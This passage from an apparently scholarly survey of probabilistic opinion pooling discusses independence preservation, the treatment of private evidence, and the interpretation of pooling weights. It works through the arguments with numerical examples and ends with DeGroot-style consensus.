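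Yang allows for such caution by limiting the requirement that order not matter to cases where the experts agree on the probability of the evidence and the evidence excludes just one world. Nothing is hidden in these cases, because everyone would have been certain of that world if the evidence had been different. A decision-maker can then consider a range of weights and value each bet by the least favourable ones. If Alice's weight can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, a ticket that pays 1 if the patient is healthy is worth 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.84. A ticket that pays 1 if the patient is ill is worth 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.14. The two values add up to 0.98, although one of the tickets is certain to pay 1, so this decision-maker is not acting on a single probability function.

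## Events that every member thinks independent

Every member of Acme's board thought that the success of one factory was independent of the success of the other, but under the board's average opinion the two are not independent. The average gives each factory a 1/2 chance of success, so independence would require a 1/4 chance that both succeed, whereas the average puts that chance at 2/9.

A pooling function satisfies independence preservation if two events that every member treats as probabilistically independent are always independent for the group too. In symbols, for any events A and B,

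if Pi(A and B) = Pi(A) × Pi(B) for every member i, then P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B).

Suppose one member gives A and B probabilities of 0.9 each, another gives them 0.1 each, and both treat the events as independent. Their probabilities for "A and B" are then 0.81 and 0.01. With equal weights, the linear pool gives A and B 0.5 each but gives "A and B" 0.41, whereas independence would require 0.25. If the group learns that A has happened and conditionalises, its probability for B rises from 0.5 to 0.41/0.5 = 0.82, although neither member would change their own probability for B on learning the same thing.

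### The size of the gap

Let two members with weights w and 1 − w give A the probabilities a1 and a2, and B the probabilities b1 and b2. The pooled probability of both events minus the product of their pooled probabilities is

[wa1b1 + (1 − w)a2b2] − [wa1 + (1 − w)a2] × [wb1 + (1 − w)b2].

After multiplying out, a1b1 and a2b2 each have the coefficient w(1 − w), and the cross terms a1b2 and a2b1 each have −w(1 − w). The gap is therefore

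w(1 − w)(a1 − a2)(b1 − b2).

In the example this is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16. The gap is zero only if one member has all the weight, the members agree about A, or they agree about B. It is positive if the member who gives A the higher probability also gives B the higher probability, and negative if that member gives B the lower one, as on Acme's board. With more than two members, the gap is the weighted covariance between their probabilities for A and for B, which can be zero by coincidence. For example, if three equally weighted members give A probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and B probabilities of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.4, they disagree about both events, but A and B are still independent in their pool.

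When the evidence is A, the difference between pooling first and updating first equals the gap divided by the pooled probability of A. So this failure is a special case of the one in the previous section.

Pennock and Wellman credit the statistician Udny Yule with observing in 1903 that events every member thinks independent can be dependent in the average. This matters in practice because independence keeps models small. A model of twenty independent yes/no questions needs only 20 probabilities, while one that allows any dependence among them needs 1,048,575. Even if all members use the same sparse network of dependences, a network for their linear pool must generally connect every event to every other. The group can avoid building that network by keeping the members' models separate and averaging their answers to each query.

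### Laddaga's objection and the racehorses

The philosopher Keith Lehrer proposed in the 1970s that groups reach a consensus by taking weighted averages. Robert Laddaga objected in 1977 that theory usually determines in advance which events are independent, so a method that overrides the members' agreement about independence must be defective. Lehrer and Wagner replied with a theorem and an example in *Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue* (1983).

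Lehrer and Wagner's theorem assumes at least three worlds, a rule that handles every profile, and eventwise independence. It also assumes that if all members give probability 0 to two events happening together, the group must too, a condition Laddaga accepted. These assumptions already imply that the rule is linear pooling. Lehrer and Wagner prove that if the rule also preserves independence, it is a dictatorship.

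The gap formula makes the proof short. Suppose one member has positive weight w and all the others share one opinion, so they count as a single member with weight 1 − w. If there are four worlds, let the chosen member give them probabilities 1/9, 2/9, 4/9 and 2/9, and let the others give them 4/9, 2/9, 1/9 and 2/9. The chosen member then gives the events "world 1 or 2" and "world 2 or 3" probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, while the others give them 2/3 and 1/3. Everyone gives world 2, where the events overlap, probability 2/9. All members therefore treat the events as independent, but the chosen member and the others disagree about the probability of each, so the gap is zero only if w = 1. With three worlds, two events can be independent only if one of them has probability 0 or 1, so the proof has to use such a case.

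Laddaga's objection therefore applies to every acceptable rule that treats events separately. Lehrer and Wagner respond by rejecting independence preservation. They imagine people assigning probabilities to the horses in a race. Suppose someone gives horse a 1/9, horse b 2/9, horse c 4/9 and the rest of the field 2/9. Then "a or b wins" is independent of "b or c wins", by the same arithmetic as before. No theory of racing implies this independence, and it would matter little to a bettor. Lehrer and Wagner say the same about competing scientific hypotheses and any other case where people start by dividing probability among rival possibilities.

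This is a good argument against protecting every pair of events, but it does not address Laddaga's concern about independence that people accept for theoretical reasons. Lehrer and Wagner concede in a note that prior judgements of independence matter for repeated trials, where averaging can produce "puzzling anomalies", and that better methods exist for some of these cases.

Dietrich and List credit Wagner with showing in 1984 that, apart from degenerate cases such as dictatorships, rules that satisfy eventwise independence do not preserve probabilistic independence. Another degenerate rule always assigns probability 1 to the same world, whatever the members think. Every event then has probability 0 or 1, which makes all events independent.

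### Why geometric pooling seems both to pass and to fail

Geometric pooling keeps A and B independent in the opening example. Their four combinations each have a geometric mean of 0.09, so each gets a probability of 0.25 after rescaling. Dietrich and List report that all geometric pools except dictatorships fail to preserve independence. This is consistent with the example because the result depends on how many worlds there are.

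Two events divide the worlds into four cells: both happen, only A happens, only B happens, or neither does. The events are independent exactly when

P(both) × P(neither) = P(only A) × P(only B).

If each cell is a single world, the equation still holds after geometric pooling, because it contains only products. More generally, suppose each world combines an answer to one question with an answer to another, and every member's probability for a world is the product of their probabilities for the two answers. Then the geometric pool's probability for a world is also the product of its probabilities for the two answers. Koliander and colleagues introduce this as an axiom for densities and call it factorization preservation.

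If a cell contains several worlds, its probability is a sum, and geometric pooling does not preserve sums. Suppose two forecasters think a storm and a strike are independent and each has a probability of 0.5. Either one would ground a flight. The forecasters disagree only about whether the flight will leave if neither happens.

| World | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|
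| Storm and strike | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.295 |
| Storm only | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.295 |
| Strike only | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.295 |
| Neither, flight leaves | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.058 |
| Neither, flight cancelled | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.058 |

The pool gives a strike a probability of 0.59, which falls to 0.5 if there is a storm. If the flight were left out, there would be only four worlds, and the same pool would keep the strike and the storm independent, each with probability 0.5. The linear pool keeps them independent with or without the flight, because the forecasters agree about the storm.

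Christian Genest and Carl Wagner studied rules under which the group's probability for a world is proportional to some function g of the members' probabilities for that world. These include linear, geometric and multiplicative pooling. They showed in 1987 that if there are at least five worlds, the only such rules that preserve independence are dictatorships.

The table also shows how the proof begins. Suppose the forecasters shift probability between the last two worlds without changing its total. A storm and a strike remain independent for both forecasters, so they must remain independent for the group:

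g(both) × [g(flight leaves) + g(flight cancelled)] = g(storm only) × g(strike only).

The shift changes nothing outside the square brackets, so the sum inside them must stay the same. Since this holds for any such shift, g must be a weighted sum of the members' probabilities, possibly plus a constant. Genest and Wagner then show that one member must have all the weight. With four worlds, no cell can be split in this way, and geometric pooling preserves every independence if every world has positive probability.

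The requirement to preserve independence can be limited to events that the model treats as basic, such as the storm, the strike and the departure. Pennock and Wellman prove that, with three or more basic events, no rule can meet even this weaker requirement while also preserving unanimity and avoiding dictatorship. Without the unanimity requirement, one rule that works is to give every world the same probability, regardless of the members' opinions.

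Geometric pooling does preserve Markov independence, in which an event is independent of everything else in the model once its immediate neighbours are known. Suppose a cold winter affects both heating bills and road accidents, which are otherwise unrelated. Each member's distribution is then a term for winter and bills multiplied by a term for winter and accidents. The geometric pool is a product of the same kind, so bills and accidents remain independent given the weather.

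For the flight, each forecaster multiplies the probability of a storm or no storm, the probability of a strike or no strike, and the probability that the flight does or doesn't depart given the first two outcomes. With neither a storm nor a strike, the geometric means of the third term over the two departure outcomes sum to 2 × √(0.96 × 0.04) = 0.39, while for the other three combinations they sum to 1. This sum acts as an extra factor that depends on the storm and the strike together, so it makes them dependent.

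### Uncertainty about who is right

Pettigrew denies that pooling must preserve shared judgements of independence. He imagines a coin whose chance of landing heads is known to be either 10% or 90%, with both equally likely. Everybody knows that the tosses don't influence each other. But heads on the first toss is evidence that the coin favours heads, so it raises the probability of heads on the second toss from 0.5 to 0.82. The numbers match those in the opening example, with each possible bias in place of a member. A person can therefore be certain that the tosses are physically independent even though they are dependent under that person's own probabilities.

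Conversely, someone's probabilities can make two events independent even though they know that the chances do not. Suppose two hypotheses about the chances of H and E both give E a chance of 0.5, and H a chance of 0.5 if E happens. The overall chance of H is 0.4 on the first hypothesis and 0.6 on the second, so E raises the chance of H on the first and lowers it on the second. Someone who finds the hypotheses equally likely gives H a probability of 0.5 whether or not E happens, so their probabilities make H and E independent. Pettigrew concludes that when all members' probabilities make two events independent, their agreement need not express a shared judgement that a group ought to respect.

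Wheeler and Lee Elkin take the opposite side in joint work presented in *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities* (Wheeler 2019). They hold that resolving a disagreement should preserve unanimous judgements that some piece of evidence is irrelevant. Pettigrew recounts their Dutch book argument for this. In the opening example, the group would pay 0.41 for a ticket that pays 1 if both events happen. If it also priced the ticket by multiplying its probabilities for A and B, it would sell the ticket back for 0.25 and lose 0.16 for certain. Pettigrew replies that members whose probabilities make two events independent need not judge them to be independent. The group then has no reason to judge them independent either, or to regard 0.25 as a fair price.

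The reply works for a group that sticks to one probability function. It does not help a group that averages again with the old weights after learning A, because that group can suffer the same kind of sure loss as Ann and Nate's. To use Pettigrew's defence, the group must also let its weights change as he proposes.

The comparison with the coin also assumes that the same member's probabilities apply to both events, just as a single bias governs both tosses. Linear pooling treats any two events this way, because the two-stage lottery picks one member and uses that member's probabilities for everything. This makes sense for a main pump and a backup of the same make. Suppose one engineer gives each pump a 10% chance of failing within a year, another gives each 0.1%, and both treat the failures as independent. The average gives a 0.5% chance that both fail, about twice the product of the pooled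 chances. If the engineers disagree because one of them suspects a design flaw, one pump's failure is evidence that the other has the flaw too, and a group that insisted on independence would dangerously underestimate the risk that both fail.

If A is snow in Norway and B is the result of an election in Peru, a member who is right about A may be wrong about B. In the opening example, a separate lottery for each event would give a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 that both happen. If a single draw settles both events with probability c, and separate draws settle them otherwise, this probability becomes 0.25 + 0.16c. Linear pooling sets c to 1 for every pair of events and independence preservation sets it to 0, but neither value seems right for most pairs.

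### Coincidences and causes

Members can also agree on independence by accident. Maynard-Reid and Chajewska consider two sources that each see six cases and use the frequencies they observe as their probabilities.

| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A only | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B only | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Neither | 2 | 1 | 3 |

In source 1's data, A occurs in 1/3 of cases, B in 1/2 and both in 1/6, so the events are independent. They are also independent in source 2's data, where the frequencies are 1/2, 2/3 and 1/3. In the twelve combined cases, both events occur 3/12 = 0.25 of the time, but independence would require 5/12 × 7/12, or about 0.243. The equally weighted linear pool matches the combined data, which in this example also match the distribution that generated the cases, so a rule that kept A and B independent would give the wrong distribution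 here.

The dependence here is tiny, and Maynard-Reid and Chajewska point out that even truly independent events almost always look slightly dependent in finite samples. An expert who reports exact independence has therefore usually assumed it rather than found it in data. How important it is to preserve that independence depends on why the expert assumed it.

Dietrich and List see no reason to preserve independence that is merely accidental. They find it more plausible to preserve only independence that reflects the causal connections between events, an idea they took up with Richard Bradley in 2014. By this standard, a pool need not preserve independence in the examples of the racehorses and the two small samples. But the standard does not justify geometric pooling, because the storm and the strike are independent for a causal reason, and geometric pooling makes them dependent.

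A group can preserve this kind of independence by following the causal order. It pools opinions about the storm, then about the strike, then about the flight for each combination of storm and strike outcomes, and multiplies the results. With simple averages at each step, the storm and the strike each keep a probability of 0.5 and stay independent, and the flight has a probability of 0.5 of leaving if neither happens.

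The drawback is that the result depends on which event comes first. In an example from Pennock and Wellman, the probability that both events occur is 0.30 when averaging in one order and 0.333 in the reverse order, although the members' opinions are the same. Pennock and Wellman prove that no rule based only on the members' probability functions can avoid this while preserving unanimity and non-dictatorship. The objection is much weaker if the members agree about what causes what, because the order is then not arbitrary, but it still applies if they agree only that two events are uncorrelated.

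Wagner (2009), in *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation*, takes a similar approach for equally reliable experts. He describes methods that preserve the epistemically significant independences in a given profile, rather than every independence in every profile. The published version (Wagner 2011) shows how a group can preserve independence among any finite set of questions that it fixes in advance.

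Such methods need care when agreement is only approximate. Suppose a group multiplies its pooled probabilities when all members treat two events as independent, and otherwise averages the members' joint probabilities as usual. In the opening example, the group's joint probability is 0.25. If the confident member then raises their joint probability from 0.81 to 0.811, they no longer treat the events as exactly independent, and the group's joint probability jumps to about 0.41.

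## What averaging does with private evidence

Two doctors each think there is an even chance that a patient has an infection. Each runs a different test and keeps the result to herself. Each result is nine times as likely if the patient has the infection as if not, so each doctor's odds rise from 1:1 to 9:1, and each reports a probability of 0.9. Suppose also that the results are conditionally independent, meaning that if someone already knew whether the patient had the infection, learning one result would not help them predict the other.

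Anyone who saw both results would multiply the even odds by nine twice, giving odds of 81 to 1, or a probability of 81/82, about 0.988. The linear pool is 0.9 whatever the weights. If the doctors had both read the same result from a single test, 0.9 would be correct, because that result should count only once. The right answer therefore depends on the evidence behind the reports as well as the probabilities reported.

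### Why the prior matters

The answer also depends on the prior, the probability the doctors shared before seeing any private evidence. Suppose the prior was 0.1 and the doctors now report 0.5 and 0.3. Both have become more confident that there is an infection, though neither thinks it more likely than not. The first doctor's odds rose from 1/9 to 1, a factor of 9, and the second's rose from 1/9 to 3/7, a factor of 27/7. Multiplying the prior odds by both factors gives odds of 27/7, or a probability of 27/34, about 0.79. The linear pool with equal weights is 0.4, and no weights can raise it above 0.5.

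Dietrich (2010), in *Bayesian Group Belief*, calculates the correct group probability for a range of priors and pairs of reports, including these:

| Prior | Both report 0.5 | Both report 0.75 | Both report 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.988 | 0.999 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.964 | 0.996 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.988 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.964 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

A higher prior lowers the group's probability because the reports stay the same down each column. If the prior is higher and the reports are the same, the private evidence gave less support to the infection, or counted against it.

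Giving more weight to better-informed members does not solve the problem, because every weighted average of 0.9 and 0.9 is 0.9. The group needs to know each member's prior as well as their current opinion. It does not need to know the evidence. If p is the shared prior and member i has updated it to Pi, then by Bayes' rule the likelihood of i's evidence in world x is proportional to Pi(x)/p(x). Multiplying the prior by this ratio for every member gives

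P(x) = c × p(x) × [P1(x)/p(x)] × ... × [Pn(x)/p(x)] = c × P1(x) × ... × Pn(x) / p(x)^(n−1).

Members can thus combine evidence they would find hard to describe, such as a juror's impression of a defendant's smile. If their priors differ, each member's ratio uses that member's own prior, and the group has to choose a prior to multiply by the members' ratios. Dietrich suggests averaging the members' priors, either linearly or geometrically. The priors rest only on shared information, so the objection to averaging current opinions does not apply to averaging them.

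### Unanimity and private evidence

The example of the two doctors gives a reason to violate unanimity preservation, which looked like the least controversial condition on a pooling function. Dietrich and List make the same objection with a climate panel whose members all give an event a probability of 0.9. If private evidence raised each member's probability to 0.9 from a much lower prior, the group's probability should be higher than 0.9. They still find unanimity preservation compelling when the members share all their information.

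Elkin and Pettigrew note that combined evidence can also refute a claim that each person's own evidence strongly supports. Suppose a lamp is lit if exactly one of two switches is on, and each switch has an independent 10% chance of being on. One person sees that the first switch is on, and another sees that the second is on. Each gives "the lamp is lit" a probability of 0.9, but together their observations prove that it is not. Averaging gives 0.9. Dietrich's formula, applied to the lamp alone, gives an even worse answer of 0.997, because the two observations are not conditionally independent. If the lamp is lit, one switch being on means that the other is off.

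Averaging may be a mistake even when people share their evidence, as a case from Christensen, also discussed by Elkin and Pettigrew, suggests. A doctor is 97% confident that a certain drug dosage is right for a patient, then learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident. Christensen thinks this should make the first doctor more confident, but any average of the two numbers would lower her confidence. His conclusion seems right even if both doctors worked from the same chart, because the colleague's answer is evidence that the first doctor did not make a mistake. People who share all their data can still have reasoned separately, so their agreement can justify more confidence.

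### The rule for separate evidence

Dietrich's formula is a form of multiplicative pooling. Dietrich and List derive this kind of pooling from individualwise Bayesianity, their name for the earlier condition on likelihoods that only one member learns. It must not matter whether that member learns the evidence before pooling or the group learns it afterwards. For every member i and every likelihood function L,

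F(P1, ..., Pi updated on L, ..., Pn) = F(P1, ..., Pn) updated on L.

Linear pooling can give different results depending on whether people pool before or after one of them gets new evidence. Suppose two doctors both start at 0.5, and one of them runs a test that raises her probability to 0.9. Averaging with equal weights now gives 0.7. If they had pooled first, the group would have started at 0.5 and the test result would have raised it to 0.9. The other doctor has no evidence against the result, but including her opinion halves its effect.

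Dietrich and List prove that the multiplicative pooling functions are the only ones that satisfy the condition, provided every member gives every world a positive probability. Multiplicative pooling satisfies it because L enters the product once, whichever member learns it. The proof of the converse starts with every member giving all worlds the same probability, and P0 is the group's opinion in that case. The first member could reach any opinion P1 by learning evidence whose likelihood in each world is proportional to P1. The condition then requires the group's opinion to become c × P0 × P1. If the second member moves to P2 in the same way, the group's opinion becomes c × P0 × P1 × P2, and repeating this for every member gives the multiplicative formula.

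The prior p determines the calibrating function P0. If nobody has private evidence, all n members hold p, and the group should too. So P0 × p^n must be proportional to p, which makes P0 proportional to 1/p^(n−1), as in Dietrich's formula. Leaving P0 out is correct only if the prior gives every world the same probability. With a prior of 0.1 and reports of 0.5 and 0.3, the uncorrected product gives 0.3, which is further from the correct 0.79 than the average of 0.4.

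Tammet and colleagues prove that for two reports, the average, the equally weighted geometric pool and the uncorrected product all exceed 1/2 exactly when the reports add up to more than 1. If the prior is 0.5 and the evidence is separate, averaging is therefore enough to pick the likelier answer. With a prior of 0.1, however, all three rules can pick the wrong answer, as they do for reports of 0.5 and 0.3.

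### Consulting people one after another

Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, argue for multiplication on different grounds. Suppose you are 40% sure that a candidate will win her election, and you read that an equally competent and well-informed columnist puts her chances at 80%. Averaging gives 60%. Multiplying the odds, 2/3 and 4, gives 8/3, which is a probability of 8/11, or about 73%. You then update your other opinions by Jeffrey conditionalisation, which keeps your probabilities given that she wins and given that she loses, and reweights them by your new probabilities for the two outcomes.

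Next you read a column whose author gives a second candidate a 60% chance of winning. The order in which you read the two columns should not affect your final probabilities. In Pettigrew and Weisberg's example, your initial probabilities for "both win", "only the first wins", "only the second wins" and "neither wins" are in the ratio 3:1:2:4. Under the multiplicative rule, the first column multiplies these four numbers by 8, 8, 2 and 2, and the second multiplies them by 6, 4, 6 and 4. In either order the result is 18:4:3:4, which gives the second candidate a 72% chance. If you average instead, the second candidate's chance is 59% when you read the column about the first candidate first, and 63% when you read it last.

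Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that multiplication without a calibrating function is the only rule that always makes the order irrelevant and also meets four conditions:

- if the other person's probability is 0.5, the result rises with your own;
- small changes in the opinions do not make the result jump;
- swapping the two opinions makes no difference;
- two opinions of 0.5 give a result of 0.5.

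They defend the last condition by saying that two people with no view on a question do not form one by combining their opinions. But a probability of 0.5 need not mean having no view. If the prior was 0.1, two doctors who each report 0.5 have both found evidence of infection, and the group's probability of infection should be 0.9. Without this condition, the rule that corrects for a fixed prior would also qualify, because it too multiplies the odds by a set factor for each report.

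Making the order irrelevant does not prevent double counting either. If another columnist simply repeats the first one's 80%, a second multiplication takes you from 73% to 91%, whereas repeated averaging would never take you above 80%. Pettigrew and Weisberg claim only that multiplication is the one rule that works in all cases where their assumptions are reasonable, not that it is always best.

### When Bayes' rule gives an average

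The supra-Bayesian approach involves estimating how probable the experts' reports would be if the event happened and if it did not. This requires a detailed model of the experts, and Dietrich and List doubt that a group could easily find one or agree on it. A weighted average would be a useful shortcut if it gave the same answer.

Steele (2012), in *Testimony as Evidence*, points out that for any prior, weights and one set of reports, one can choose likelihoods that make a Bayesian model produce the weighted average. *An interpretation of weights in linear opinion pooling* likewise calls this unsurprising, since Bayesian models can represent many ways of changing one's mind. It is more informative to ask which assumptions lead to a weighted average for all the reports that experts might make.

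Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, give one answer. A decision-maker has probability p for an event A and is about to hear the experts' probabilities q1 to qn. She has specified only the mean of the distribution from which the reports will come, and she requires her formula to satisfy a certain consistency condition. Bayes' rule then leads to

λ0p + λ1q1 + ... + λnqn.

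A Bayesian's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities she might have after hearing the reports. If she knows only the mean of the reports, and her formula has to meet this requirement for every distribution with that mean, the formula must be linear. With a curved formula, the average would depend on how spread out the reports are, even when their mean is the same.

Averaging is therefore reasonable for someone who knows very little about how the experts' reports relate to the truth or to each other, but someone who knows more should use that knowledge. Genest and Schervish also derive a product formula for a decision-maker who considers the reports conditionally independent, both when A happens and when it does not.

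DeGroot and Mortera (1991), in *Optimal Linear Opinion Pools*, consider a group whose members start with the same prior for an unknown quantity and then see different data. They find the best pool of any form when the data are conditionally independent. When the data are not, they find the best weights for a linear pool if the group wants to minimise its expected squared error. For two members whose errors have variances v1 and v2 and covariance k, the weight on the first member's estimate that minimises this error is

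w1 = (v2 − k) / (v1 + v2 − 2k).

If the first member has seen everything the second has and more, then k = v1 and the formula gives her a weight of 1. But even the best weighted average is not always the best estimate. The two doctors are equally well informed, so symmetry suggests equal weights, and the pool stays at 0.9.

### Trusting two experts at once

Averaging also conflicts with a natural way of trusting experts. Suppose two forecasters give probabilities q1 and q2 for rain. You would adopt either forecast if you heard only that one, and you would average them with fixed positive weights if you heard both. After hearing only q1, you should expect your final probability to be q1 on average. Your final probability is a weighted average of q1 and q2, so you must also expect q2 to be q1 on average. Likewise, after hearing only q2, you must expect q1 to be q2 on average.

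The first requirement makes the expected value of q1 × q2 equal to that of q1², and the second makes it equal to that of q2². The expected value of (q1 − q2)² is therefore zero, so the plan to average is coherent only if you are certain that the forecasters will agree, in which case averaging is unnecessary. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses this conflict to argue against averaging as a general response to testimony.

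The correct answer can still be close to an average. Tammet and colleagues describe two evaluations of the same system, each on 20 tasks. The system fails 12 tasks in one evaluation and 18 in the other, and all failure rates seemed equally likely beforehand. If the two sets of tasks do not overlap, the probabilities that the system will fail its next task are as follows.

| | Probability of failure |
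|---|---|
| First evaluator | 13/22 = 0.591 |
| Second evaluator | 19/22 = 0.864 |
| Average of the two | 0.727 |
| Product of the two, rescaled | 0.901 |
| Correct answer from all 40 tasks | 31/42 = 0.738 |

Here the evidence is private, but averaging is nearly right and multiplying is badly wrong. The two runs are not conditionally independent given the result of the next task, because both runs and that result depend on the unknown failure rate. The correct formula in this example is 0.524q1 + 0.524q2 − 0.048p, where p = 0.5 is the prior. It is linear, and the small negative weight on the prior avoids the conflict between the two forecasters.

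Multiplication gives the correct answer if the evaluators pool their whole distributions for the failure rate and then use the result to calculate the probability for the next task. So multiplicative pooling requires worlds detailed enough to make the members' evidence conditionally independent. A panel that collects only a probability for one event lacks that detail.

### Objections from Bradley and Steele

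In *Learning from Others*, the philosopher Richard Bradley asks whether linear averaging is compatible with Bayesian belief revision. Someone who averages will want to know that they could have reached the same opinion by starting with some prior probabilities over reports and hypotheses and conditionalising on the reports.

Steele recounts Bradley's 2007 objection that averaging treats independent and dependent experts alike. Let r1 be the probability of the first expert's report if b is true, divided by the report's overall probability, and define r2 likewise for the second expert. If the two reports are independent, both overall and given b, a listener with prior p should move to p × r1 × r2. If they are perfectly correlated, the second adds nothing and the listener should move to p × r1. These results are equal only if r2 = 1, meaning the second expert's report has no bearing on b. But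 an average with fixed weights gives the same answer in both cases.

Steele replies that a listener can use one set of weights for a group of independent experts and another for a group whose opinions depend on each other, just as the listener might weight the same people differently on rainfall and on unemployment. This answers the objection that averaging must ignore dependence, although Steele admits it is unclear how to turn facts about a group into weights. It does not help with the two doctors, because any weighted average of two reports of 0.9 is 0.9, not 0.988.

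Steele finds a more serious problem when a listener hears testimony on several questions in turn. The result of averaging then depends on the order of the testimony, as it did with the two newspaper columns, unless the weights carry even more information about the context. Steele concludes that the parameters of any shortcut for updating should play a certain minimal role, which they can do in a modified form of averaging but not in the standard form.

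### Whether averaging has an epistemic justification

Dietrich and List argue that linear pooling has no epistemic justification. In their view, a group that wants its opinion to reflect the evidence should satisfy external Bayesianity if its members' information is shared, and individualwise Bayesianity if it is private. Linear pooling never satisfies individualwise Bayesianity, and it satisfies external Bayesianity only when one member gets all the weight. It can still be defended on procedural grounds, as a fair way to represent the members' opinions on each issue. A medical panel reporting its members' opinions can say 0.9, but a doctor treating the patient would want to know that the combined evidence supports 0.988.

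This verdict seems too strong for some cases of shared evidence. If two experts read the same report differently and the group is sure that exactly one reading is right, the rules of probability require the group to average their opinions, weighting each by the probability that its reading is right. This gives averaging an epistemic justification, but a limited one, because these weights, like Ann's and Nate's, have to change with new evidence.

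When evidence partly overlaps, none of the simple rules is right. Suppose three jurors start at 0.5, and two witnesses each give testimony that is three times as likely if the defendant is guilty. The first juror hears one witness, the second hears the other, and the third hears both. The jurors give guilt probabilities of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.9. The total evidence supports 0.9, but linear pooling with equal weights gives 0.8 and geometric pooling gives 0.81. Multiplicative pooling gives 0.988 because it counts each witness twice.

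Dietrich extends the multiplicative formula to such cases by also asking subgroups for opinions based only on what all their members know. The first and third jurors share one witness's testimony, as do the second and third, so each pair reports 0.75. The jury can then divide out the evidence it would otherwise count twice, and arrives at 0.9. But if every subgroup of a ten-person panel shared something that nobody else knew, the panel would need 1,023 separate opinions. Dietrich notes that members can avoid the procedure by telling everyone else what their subgroup knows, if they can describe it.

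Often nobody knows how much the evidence overlaps. Suppose the two doctors are equally likely to have read the same test result or two separate ones, and that every test is right 90% of the time. If both report 0.9, the correct probability is about 0.94. Averaging gives 0.9, which is underconfident, and multiplying gives 0.988, which is overconfident. Overconfidence loses more in log score. A group that says 0.988 when 0.9 is correct loses 0.127 on average, while one that says 0.9 when 0.988 is correct loses 0.066.

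Tammet and colleagues measured how much choosing the wrong rule lowers the score in two simulations of 100,000 rounds. In one, two sources had separate evidence and a prior of 0.5. In the other, each source gave the probability under one of two equally likely readings of a question. The table shows how much each rule improved on always answering 0.5, in base-2 log score.

| | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative |
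|---|---|---|---|
| Separate evidence | 0.326 | 0.345 | 0.415 |
| Alternative readings | 0.060 | 0.058 | −0.025 |

Averaging lost about a fifth of the possible gain with separate evidence, but with alternative readings, multiplying did worse than ignoring both sources. A group that cannot tell which situation it is in therefore has an epistemic reason to prefer some kind of average to a product. This is not a reason to prefer linear to geometric pooling, which did better with separate evidence and almost as well with alternative readings.

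## What the weights mean and how they are set

The theorem of Aczél, Wagner and McConway shows that a group that treats events separately and respects unanimity must take a weighted average of its members' probabilities, but it allows any non-negative weights that sum to 1. Depending on the weights, the climate experts who gave 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 could report any group probability from 0.3 to 0.7. A chair who set the weights after hearing the experts could pick an answer in that range and then find weights that produce it.

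Critics have therefore called the weights arbitrary. Genest and Zidek wrote in their review, in a passage that Dietrich quotes, that "no definite indications can be given" about how to choose or interpret them. Genest and McConway (1990), in *Allocating the weights in the linear opinion pool*, went through the interpretations that other writers had proposed. A member's weight might be

- the probability that the member's opinion is correct;
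- the probability that the member is better than everyone else in the group;
- a measure of how accurate the member has been;
- a coefficient from a statistical regression of outcomes on the members' opinions;
- a rating of how much people trust the member.

In *An interpretation of weights in linear opinion pooling*, the philosopher Jan-Willem Romeijn finds each of these readings incomplete. It is unclear what would make a probability correct, since rain does not prove that a forecast of 0.7 was right. This reading does make sense when the members' distributions are rival models and exactly one of them is true. A regression coefficient is easy to estimate from records, but it is not a belief about anyone's reliability. Trust is the right kind of belief, but people may have no basis for their ratings. To answer the charge, a defender of linear pooling needs to explain what makes a weight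 right and how to find it.

### One set of weights for every event

It would be natural to give each member more weight on the topics they know best. Dietrich and List point out that such weights can violate additivity. Suppose two experts give three worlds these probabilities:

| World | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| y | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| z | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If the group follows expert 1 on x and expert 2 on y, x and y each get 0.6, which adds up to 1.2 even without z. The total is still too high if the specialist's weight is only 0.75, because x and y then get 0.5 each and the agreed 0.2 for z brings the total to 1.2. In this example, the total is 1 only if expert 1 has the same weight on x as on y.

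The group could follow the specialists completely and rescale the results so that they sum to 1, which gives 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14. But z then falls below the 0.2 that both experts gave it, and its probability depends on the experts' probabilities for x and y. Or expert 1 could settle the probability of x, and expert 2 could divide the rest between y and z. Expert 2 thinks y is three times as likely as z, so the group's probabilities become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If expert 2 goes first instead, they become 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The order changes the probabilities of x and y, and either way z gets only half of what both experts gave it.

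A panel can use different weights for sea ice and for inflation, as long as it never needs a probability for the two together. If it does need one, it can pool the two topics separately and add its own estimate of how they are correlated, as in Dietrich and List's method for basic events. The result is not a linear pool of the members' opinions about the combined events. In a linear pool, a weight has to reflect how much the group should rely on a member's whole probability function, which is harder to judge than skill at one topic.

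### Weights as mutual respect

The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974 that members set the weights themselves, and Lehrer and Wagner developed this into a theory of rational consensus in 1981. Each member divides a total weight of 1 among everyone in the group, including herself, according to how much she respects their judgement. She then repeatedly replaces her opinion with her own weighted average of everyone's current opinions. The weights stay the same from one round to the next (Wolitzky, *The DeGroot Learning Model*, 2022).

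Suppose member 1 gives a weight of 0.8 to her own opinion and 0.2 to member 2's, while member 2 gives 0.4 to member 1's opinion and 0.6 to her own. The rows of the weight matrix are then (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6). If the members start with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 for some event, their opinions change as follows.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.900 | 0.300 |
| After one round | 0.780 | 0.540 |
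| After two rounds | 0.732 | 0.636 |
| After three rounds | 0.713 | 0.674 |
| Limit | 0.700 | 0.700 |

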